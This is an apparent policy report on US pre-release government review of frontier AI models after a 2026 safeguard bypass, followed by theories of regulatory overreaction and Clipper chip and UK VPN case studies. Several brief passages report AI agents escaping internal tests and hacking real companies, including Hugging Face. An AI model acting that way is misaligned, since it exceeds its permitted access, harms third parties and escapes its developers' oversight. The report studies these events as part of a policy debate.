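Fable 5 came back on 1 July with conditions. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to coordinate its future launches with the government. In its newsletter *AISN #76*, the Center for AI Safety expected government involvement to become normal for other leading developers too. Officials had already asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and by August the White House had a framework for reviewing such models before release.

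The review policy is older than the jailbreak that Amazon reported, so the jailbreak can't have caused all of this. Some later pressure for stricter rules came from AI agents that got out of tests and hacked real companies, which is a different failure from a user getting past a filter.

### An order that came first

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. It required officials to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and to set the score above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified.

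Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. No clause limits how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a company that followed every step could wait much longer than a month to release the model publicly.

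Anthropic and OpenAI had already been letting government testers examine their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the earlier draft allowed 90 days for review and that the release of the first Mythos model in April was part of the motivation. A jump in hacking ability therefore prompted the order, when nobody had reported a bypass of Fable 5.

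The export controls of 12 June did not result from this process either. The Brennan Center points out that the classified tests could not have been ready, and that the order had given the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing them. The bypass may help explain why companies have treated a voluntary review as mandatory, but it can't explain why the United States decided to review models.

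### OpenAI waits for approval

Within two weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 partners. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. The public got it on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release, once the administration had approved a broad release, as Quartz (2026) reported.

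Officials made the request before anyone outside could have broken the released model's safeguards, so the model's capabilities explain the request better than a safeguard failure does. Quartz lists its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity among the reasons for the scrutiny. Biology stands out because the tests in the June order cover only hacking.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that, in tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the flagship version found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety policy, while accepting that such thresholds can't anticipate every use.

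OpenAI had also prepared a layered defence. The model refuses prohibited requests. Classifiers check answers as the model writes them, and in riskier cases can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Staff can then look for suspicious patterns across an account. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This is a serious effort, but the number of hours doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to break.

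Sam Altman called the review a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The next developer can learn little from this description about what it would have to show. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company described its cooperation as the quickest route to a broad release.

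The export controls on Anthropic probably influenced that choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls them an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The evidence is circumstantial, but a company that had just seen its main rival lose two models would have had to consider that the same could happen to it.

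### A framework the public can't read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what is known about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several offices take part, so no single agency is in charge. The administration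 encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

Fortune (2026) reported that companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but many others did not know what was in it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. That month, the administration agreed to produce documents after the Protect Democracy Project filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but in November it declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release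 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. If officials published the hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which tasks the government worries about most. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish which kinds of model need review, who decides and how developers can appeal.

### Is it a licence?

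Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the June order does not require permission or penalise anyone who goes ahead without it. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that, after Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The administration maintains that companies take part by choice.

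Several analysts with different politics think the system has become a licensing regime in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls, the GPT-5.6 approval and the secret framework together amount to one, though no single step created it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result "de facto involuntary licensing". Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the request to OpenAI settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

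The description fits GPT-5.6 well, because the government asked for a restriction, the company complied and officials later gave permission for a broad launch. It's less clear whether the description fits later cases. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, which could reflect pressure or continue the testing that other companies had accepted for two years. Just Security observed before the Fable 5 order that companies often join voluntary schemes for self-interested reasons. The best evidence would come from a company that declined the review and released its model anyway. If the government did nothing in response, that would show the review was voluntary.

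Whether developers can find out what they have to do matters more than what the policy is called. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in June that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. An ordinary licensing law would at least have to state its requirements, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable 5 decision the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

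Uncertainty also costs developers money. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn much of their return in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred companies a government approves.

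Government review could also lead to favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a long-standing opponent of this president, describes a hypothetical in which an administration gives one political party early access before an election and withholds it from the other. The James Madison Institute, which has very different politics, also warns that a regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. The administration's feud with Anthropic makes that warning more credible.

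### The case for reviewing models first

These objections don't show that the government should avoid reviewing powerful models before release. Withdrawing Fable 5 took away a product that people had already built into their work, while reviewing GPT-5.6 before release delayed one that users did not yet have. If officials are going to object to a model, it is much less disruptive for them to do so before release.

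Early access can also make everyone safer, whether or not the model's safeguards hold. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. A head start of a few weeks may be enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment, think some government review will probably be necessary, and they recommend starting with voluntary tests through CAISI.

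The June order also directs officials to build a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A workable mandatory system would need one, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Such a test might have helped settle the Fable 5 dispute.

A month is much less useful for biological threats, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want preparations such as DNA synthesis screening, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment to begin before a dangerous model arrives. Otherwise, delaying the model would be the only way to get more time.

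Review before release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had hacked other organisations three times, as Forlini reports. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal tests over the summer. In these cases, the danger arose while companies were still testing. The framework's limits on employee access would help only during the review, and by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

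### Why open weights are the hardest case

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on computers they control or supervise. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. People value these *open-weight* models because they are cheap to adapt, can be used without sending private data to another company, and let researchers examine them directly.

The same freedom defeats most of the safeguards described so far, so a defence in depth loses most of its layers at once when the weights become public. A classifier on the company's servers has no effect on a copy that runs elsewhere. Users can train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can't monitor private copies, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model after finding a problem.

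So a review based on built-in safeguards will almost always go badly for an open-weight model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the standard for release "may be prohibitively high". A reviewer can ask whether a closed model's filters are good enough, but has to assume that someone will remove an open model's filters, so the developer must show that the model is acceptably safe without any. As models become more capable, fewer open ones could pass, however carefully their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests.

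For now, though, open-weight developers face the lightest federal rules. Axios reports that the August framework excludes open models and explicitly avoids restricting them once released. This spares them a test they could not pass, but it also means that officials review a closed model, which its developer can still repair or withdraw, and not a similar open model, which nobody can recall.

A crisis could end the exemption. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think national security agencies could easily persuade political leaders to ban open models if no better method were ready. They want CAISI to work now on tests that assume the safeguards will fail in use. The tests could measure what a modified model can do and how much it adds to the tools people already have.

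A ban would also face legal and practical problems. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right choke points, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

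### Leaving the dangerous material out of training

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

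The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A user who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro still got far more hacking ability than its predecessor had offered.

This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that strong cybersecurity abilities emerge when developers train models as software engineers. Moonshot could remove training material on attacking computers, but it couldn't remove a general understanding of code without ruining the product. Filtering might work better for a subject that depends more on specialised facts. Even then, someone with the weights and suitable material could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

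For open-weight developers, this approach is still more useful than a filter that stops applying once someone downloads the model. A reviewer can measure its effect in the weights themselves. The measured result doesn't support relying on it alone, at least for hacking.

### Anthropic pauses releases of its own accord

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as quoted by Johnson. No government order had required the pause. The classifiers did not yet meet the standard that Anthropic thought more capable models needed.

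The explanation is about capability and does not mention a new bypass. Before launching Fable 5, the company had also responded to more capable models by widening its biology filter to block more questions, but this time it held back the models instead.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The training delay and the release pause address different dangers, though some news coverage conflated them. The release pause keeps existing models away from people who might misuse them, while the training delay gives the company more time before it creates a more powerful model that might cause trouble on its own.

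Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. This addresses some of the risk that a review before public release would miss. These steps cost the company sales, which makes them more credible than a promise. But the company can reverse them at any time, and Amodei does not want Anthropic to hold back indefinitely while its competitors continue.

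### What Congress might make permanent

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

The proposals differ in how much they would control in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create explicit licensing by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

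It's hard to say how much the events of June influenced these proposals. The Center for American Progress welcomed the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. It wants legislation both to check the president's new power over releases and to address the "rogue model hacking incidents", but those are the think tank's reasons, not necessarily the sponsors'. The proposals themselves offer only a hint. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which fits an agent that breaks into another company much better than a user who tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack.

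A law that responds to the agent incidents needs to cover models before release, while one that responds to the Fable 5 order also needs to restrain the government. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, the government could still have acted within a day in June, but it would have had to explain its decision afterwards.

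Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any law to include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. He prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, and suggests Congress could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is necessary. Binding rules would stop competitors from gaining on Anthropic while it waits, so the company has a commercial interest in them as well as a safety argument.

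Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. The Democrats will then control the House, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority, Johnson reports. They won the majority after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centres, so lawmakers have reasons to act that are largely unrelated to the filter bypass in June.

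## Why rules tighten after a safeguard fails

Some tightening after a bypass is ordinary learning. People rely on a safeguard because they think it is strong, and a bypass gives them reason to think it is weaker than they believed. The strength of that reason depends on how surprising the bypass was.

### How far one bypass should move an estimate

Suppose officials think a filter has an 80 per cent chance of being strong and a 20 per cent chance of being weak. They give skilled testers a month to get past it. The testers succeed, having had a 5 per cent chance of beating a strong filter and a 50 per cent chance of beating a weak one.

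Of 1,000 filters in the same position, about 800 would be strong and 200 weak. The testers would beat 40 of the strong ones and 100 of the weak ones. Since 100 of the 140 beaten filters would be weak, the officials should now put the chance that theirs is weak at about 71 per cent.

Now suppose the testers found only a narrow bypass, of a kind found in 90 per cent of strong filters and 99 per cent of weak ones. They would bypass 720 strong filters and 198 weak ones, so the chance that the officials' filter is weak would rise from 20 to 22 per cent.

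Both results come from Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of weakness after the bypass = odds before × (chance of such a bypass if the filter is weak ÷ chance if it is strong)

The odds start at 1 to 4. The ratio in brackets is 10 for the surprising bypass and 1.1 for the expected one. Even if five expected bypasses each counted as separate evidence, they would raise the chance of weakness only to 29 per cent.

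Anthropic had predicted before launch that someone would find a narrow way past Fable 5's filters, so for the company, Amazon's report had a ratio close to 1. Officials who had not taken in that prediction would have been surprised by the same report. A universal jailbreak in the first week would have surprised everyone.

A developer could abuse this reasoning by predicting failures of every kind. A prediction should count in the developer's favor only if the developer specified beforehand what sort of bypass to expect and roughly how many. If the developer forecasts two narrow bypasses a month and testers find ten, that is evidence that the filter is less reliable than the developer believed, even if each bypass is narrow.

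The arithmetic also doesn't resolve the official's complaint that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A 20 per cent chance of a weak filter may have been too high for a model that powerful. If so, it was too high before anyone found the bypass, and the complaint is about the decision to release the model.

### How alarm spreads

Responses often go further than this kind of evidence can support. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from what psychologists call the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. An *availability cascade* begins when a striking event makes a danger easy to picture. People talk about the danger, which makes it seem more likely, so more people talk about it.

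Two motives keep the process going. Some people know little about the danger and reasonably assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they would lose approval by voicing them. Activists, companies or officials can also strengthen a cascade on purpose, for selfish or generous reasons.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 local newspapers reported that chemicals were coming to the surface. Early tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. Residents organised, the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril", and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980, after the press obtained a study of chromosome damage that reviewers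 later rejected, President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families.

That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Yet Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among residents, and that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk.

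The example is more complicated than it looks. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the EPA was already drafting a law on waste dumps before the publicity. A law about dumps across the country could also be worthwhile even if the danger at this one was small. A 2008 follow-up by New York's health department reported somewhat more birth defects than expected among the children of former residents, though the numbers were small. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns like this one often do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they use a vivid story to make their own case about how such stories persuade people.

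A cascade can also happen in a small group. In June 2026, at least five companies contacted senior officials within a day of Amazon's warning about Fable 5. The public record does not show how many had examined the bypass themselves rather than repeating someone else's warning. The security experts who signed the letter against the export controls without having read Amazon's paper may also have been relying on other people's judgment.

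### Old proposals and sudden events

A cascade explains why people want something done, but not why they choose a particular rule. The political scientist Thomas Birkland offers part of an answer in *After Disaster* (1997), his study of *focusing events*. These are sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time.

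Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The size of the disaster mattered less than one might expect, and much depended on whether organised groups were ready to use it to press for change. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. Environmental groups pushed for legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. No comparable lobby pushed for measures to prevent hurricane damage, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

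On this account, the event prompts policymakers to adopt proposals that someone had already written. That matches the report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. It also makes any claim that a bypass "caused" a rule harder to support. A better question is whether the rule would have been worth having without the bypass. If so, the mistake was not adopting it sooner. If not, its supporters need to show that the bypass revealed the specific problem their rule addresses.

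### What officials stand to lose

In the early 2010s the Dutch interior ministry ran a programme on what it called the "risk regulation reflex", the tendency of governments to respond to an incident with rules out of proportion to the risk. Marie-Jeanne Schiffelers and Margo Trappenburg described it in 2012 as a vicious circle. Each new rule implies that the government can prevent such incidents, so the next incident looks like a government failure and creates pressure for another rule.

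Politicians usually explain such rules by saying that the public demands them. Research for the Dutch programme suggested that citizens were more level-headed than officials assumed, and that many accepted some accidents would happen. People may respond differently after a disaster than they do to a researcher in calmer times. Still, officials who misread public opinion could create much of the pressure they think they are responding to.

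Officials have a personal incentive to be cautious. If someone misuses an AI model the week after a minister learns of a bypass, people will ask why the minister did nothing. But nobody can prove that withdrawing the model was unnecessary if no attack follows. Withdrawal does harm the programmers and biologists who lose a useful tool, but the harm is spread among them, and few of them know whom to blame.

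Maor (2012) puts more weight on psychology in *Policy overreaction*, building on the finding that many people are overconfident and trust their intuitions too much. In Maor's framework, overreaction can follow good events as well as bad ones, and can occur even when officials have assessed the information accurately. The article is conceptual, so it helps sort cases but does not measure how often overreaction happens.

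Later, Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, defined an overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, counting both real and perceived costs and benefits. Including perceptions makes the definition useful for studying politics but awkward for judging a rule, because a popular restriction has a perceived benefit even if it does nothing to stop attackers.

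Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. A workshop text from IPPA, the International Public Policy Association, adds a third kind of explanation, in which an organisation's routines, values and myths produce the error. These differences matter for prevention because better evidence can help an official who has misjudged a risk, but it will do little to stop one who wants to look tough before an election.

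### Why the rules stay

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not to its earlier size. This is the *ratchet* effect, named after a wheel that turns in only one direction. New agencies acquire staff and clients, people get used to the new powers, and the legal precedent remains available for the next crisis.

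Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, when the United States was at peace, President Roosevelt used the act in a very different emergency, to close every bank in the country.

Higgs was a committed critic of big government. The severe depression of the 1890s doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, because it produced no lasting expansion of government. Higgs attributed this largely to leaders who still believed in limited government. A crisis therefore makes a ratchet possible, but whether one occurs depends partly on what people believe about government.

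The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which is short for emergency powers, but policy did not return to its starting point. Anthropic had made new commitments, and the Commerce Department had asserted that it could treat access to a model as an export. Changes that outlast an emergency can be useful. The bridge inspections that began in 1971 continued after the emergency that led to them and have made drivers safer.

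### When there is only one control to tighten

Even a calm, well-informed government can only use the powers it has. The FCC regulated television receivers, so it tried to change receivers. The White House controlled research grants, so its DNA screening policy binds grant recipients. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could require an export licence, but it had no power designed for ordering a narrower repair to Fable 5.

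Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of future crises in which policymakers' only option is a crackdown. They note that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, proposed that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. Officials had moved from a light touch to the idea of full licensing within weeks, with little in between.

A single blunt control also makes it harder to learn about problems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe "governance by streetlight", in which the government acts on what it sees and misses what developers conceal. An executive who expects a ban after reporting dangerous capabilities may not report them. Officials then hear about fewer problems, and the ones they do hear about are more likely to shock them.

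This structural explanation does not require anyone to be frightened, ambitious or irrational. Unlike the psychological theories, it also suggests that giving officials several smaller controls before they need them would help.

### Resilience or restricted access

Some critics would go further and rely less on controlling access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policymakers should prioritize resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm. They objected that restricting powerful AI to a few actors is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure.

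One example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a criminal or a marketing department. An email service can examine the sender, the link and the thousands of identical copies, and a login system can ask for more than a password. These defences work whether a person, an American model or a Chinese model wrote the message, and they still work after a model is jailbroken.

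*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to Anthropic's hacking-capable models. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the most advanced closed ones by six to nine months. If so, restricting access to Mythos can only delay wider access to similar abilities, and an open model with them should appear within about a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score on a hacking test in the autumn fits that forecast, although the score alone does not show that the model matched Mythos.

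The essay's other complaint is about money and attention. Finding flaws does not repair them, and many organisations already struggle to install fixes quickly enough. The administration also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect US networks. The proposed cut is a good reason to worry about resilience, but the Stimson Center gives no evidence that restricting models caused it, and a government could make either decision without the other.

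The essay also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. This matters because six to nine months is a long time if defenders use it to repair software. The case against restriction is much stronger when nobody uses the delay.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that society cannot absorb some harms after they happen. A company may be able to restore lost data from a backup, but deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that society's defences take too long to build once a dangerous model exists. They also consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible, and far slower and more expensive to pursue than the equivalent for software.

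This is a good argument for restricting access to some biological help from AI models now, while defences are poor. It is also an argument for building those defences sooner, since access restrictions must provide all the protection until they exist. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast particular harms spread, how much of the damage people can reverse, and how long the alternative defences would take to build. These factors vary by harm, so a policy that suits phishing could be reckless for smallpox.

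### Four questions for judging a new rule

None of these explanations proves that a rule is wrong. A frightened official can make a good rule, and one who wants votes can make a necessary one. To decide whether an escalation is overreach, it helps to ask about the rule itself:

1. What did the bypass add to the tools that attackers already had?
2. Does the new rule close that gap?
3. What does the rule cost honest users?
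4. Does the rule end once someone has closed the gap?

The first question asks for the capability gain, measured on the hardest tasks that the bypass makes possible as well as on easy ones.

A rule can also respond to a real gap without closing it. Banning one website from linking to DeCSS did not remove the program from hundreds of others. Anyone proposing a restriction should be able to describe an attacker it would stop and explain why that attacker would not use another route.

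The harms of a restriction include the new risks it creates. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that precautions in general bring hazards of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything at once. Banning a hacking tool, for example, may keep it from the people who repair hospital software as well as from attackers, and a policymaker who counts only the effect on attackers will always favour the ban.

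A rule that does badly on the other questions can still be acceptable if it has an end date. Officials who have just heard of a bypass may not know how much risk it adds, so it may be sensible to impose a broad two-week pause while specialists find out. The same pause is much harder to defend with no end date and no test for lifting it. To keep a rule in place for longer, officials need a reason that will persist, such as a gap that nobody knows how to close.

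Under the test, people must say which answer they dispute, and that would have been an improvement in June 2026. The test does not produce a score, and people who agree on every answer may still disagree about how much inconvenience a small reduction in a terrible risk is worth.

### Looking for failures that ended differently

The theories share a weakness because researchers who study overreaction choose cases in which somebody reacted. Copy protection, DNA screening and Fable 5 are also well documented partly because they led to new or proposed rules. Suppose 1,000 bypasses occur and ten lead to stricter laws. A historian who studies only those ten will find escalation every time and could conclude that it is the normal result, even though it happened in 1 per cent of cases.

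Estimating how often rules tighten after a bypass would require a list of bypasses compiled regardless of what happened next. A developer's complete log of jailbreak reports would be one place to start. Two cases that ended differently can't establish the rate either, but they can show whether the explanations also account for restraint.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a government-designed chip for encrypting telephone calls. The Clipper chip would protect a conversation from ordinary eavesdroppers, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. With each call, the chip sent a small packet of data that identified the chip and contained what investigators would need to decrypt the call.

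In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could replace the packet with a counterfeit that the other telephone would accept. The call would stay encrypted and the government's key would be useless. *The New York Times* put the discovery on its front page that June. Officials replied, with some justification, that the method was too slow for most calls, since producing a counterfeit took Blaze's equipment around 40 minutes.

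The policy faded, though the government could have designed a better chip and made it compulsory. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration would explore other approaches. Within about two years the chip, whose main buyer had been the government, was effectively dead.

Blaze's paper was only part of the reason. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies had opposed the chip from the start, and foreign customers did not want to buy telephones whose keys were held by the US government. The flaw gave opponents a simple new argument that the plan would not work. Birkland's account fits well, because organised groups were ready to use the event, and in this case they wanted less control.

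The flaw also had no victims, and most people would have been glad to know they could keep a call private. It gave criminals little, because free encryption software without a government key was already available on the internet. A careful criminal had no reason to buy a Clipper telephone and then defeat it. The free software was a much larger gap in the government's access, and repairing the chip would not have closed it.

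The bypass helped to end one design, but the government kept seeking access for years afterward. Officials proposed other ways of storing keys where investigators could reach them, and in 1997 a House committee approved a version of an encryption bill that would have required such access in products sold in the United States. The bill never became law, and in January 2000 the government substantially relaxed its export controls on encryption.

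### Age checks and VPNs in Britain

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required many websites to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. A virtual private network, or VPN, can get around such a check by making a user appear to be in another country. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) cites figures from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, showing that the number of daily VPN app users in the UK temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million after the rules began, then fell to 900,000 by November. Nobody knew how many of the new users were children.

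Politicians soon turned their attention to VPNs. In a House of Lords debate in September 2025, a minister said the government was monitoring the problem and that services promoting VPNs as a way past age checks could face enforcement, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). In December a peer asked whether Ofcom would make websites look for signs that a VPN user was a British child, as Australia's regulator does. The minister answered that evidence was limited, according to Hansard's *Children* (2025). The government then asked the public about age limits for VPNs. On 16 June 2026, a day after announcing a ban on social media for under-16s, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a further statement on VPNs in July, PC Gamer reported.

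In July, the government's technology department announced in *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026) that it would neither ban VPNs nor put an age limit on them. By then the conditions for escalation had seemed to be in place, with a visible bypass, a worried public and a proposal ready to use.

Stan (2026), in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*, attributes the decision to the government's own research. BMG Research had surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 that May. About 39 per cent had got past an age check at least once, but most of them had done so by pretending to be someone else, usually with a false date of birth. Only 7 per cent of all the children surveyed used a VPN to reach age-restricted sites. Asked a slightly different question, 10 per cent said they had got past a check by changing their apparent location.

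These figures rely on what children reported, often on a device a parent had just handed them, so the true figures may be higher. VPN users were more likely than other children to have got past a check (56 per cent against 33 per cent). They were also older, but that did not fully explain the difference. VPNs were therefore part of the problem, but restricting them would not have affected the most common methods.

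An age limit on VPNs does poorly on the four questions. It would have closed a minor route while many sites still accepted a false birthday. Children could have moved to VPN companies that ignored British law and might be less safe. Adults would have had to prove their age to use an ordinary security tool, and the proposal gave no indication of when the requirement would end. VPN companies, which had sales to protect, made several of these objections, but the children's charity NSPCC also opposed a ban, arguing that it would remove useful protection without making children much safer.

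The survey did roughly what Kuran and Sunstein hoped better public information could do, by replacing a dramatic graph with a measurement. It probably wasn't the only reason for restraint. Ministers had just announced a very popular ban on social media for under-16s, so they were in little danger of looking weak. They could also use the government's power over websites under the Online Safety Act. DSIT chose to put more pressure on websites, asking Ofcom to study how they could detect and prevent bypasses, including through VPNs.

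Age checks are still spreading. On 30 October, Ofcom backed four kinds of age check for the under-16 rule, and many adults will have to pass one too (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*). This broader restriction follows from the social media ban rather than from the use of VPNs. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act* (2026) reported in November that the new rule could bring VPNs under pressure again.

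As of early December 2026, Britain has no age limit on VPNs, but the government has promised to review the matter within a year of the social media ban, which it expects to start in spring 2027. When BMG Research ran its survey, only 45 per cent of children had met any of the more advanced age checks, such as an identity document or a face scan. Once entering a false birthday stops working, some of the children who relied on it may turn to VPNs, which mattered little in July 2026 but could become the main way around the checks.

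## How safety cases argue that misuse safeguards are good enough

Children had already begun using VPNs when British ministers learned how much these weakened age checks. In a safety case, a developer tries to find such weaknesses before release by writing down why people should be safe and which safeguards that depends on. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critical study of how AI researchers now use it.

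### The four parts, applied to misuse

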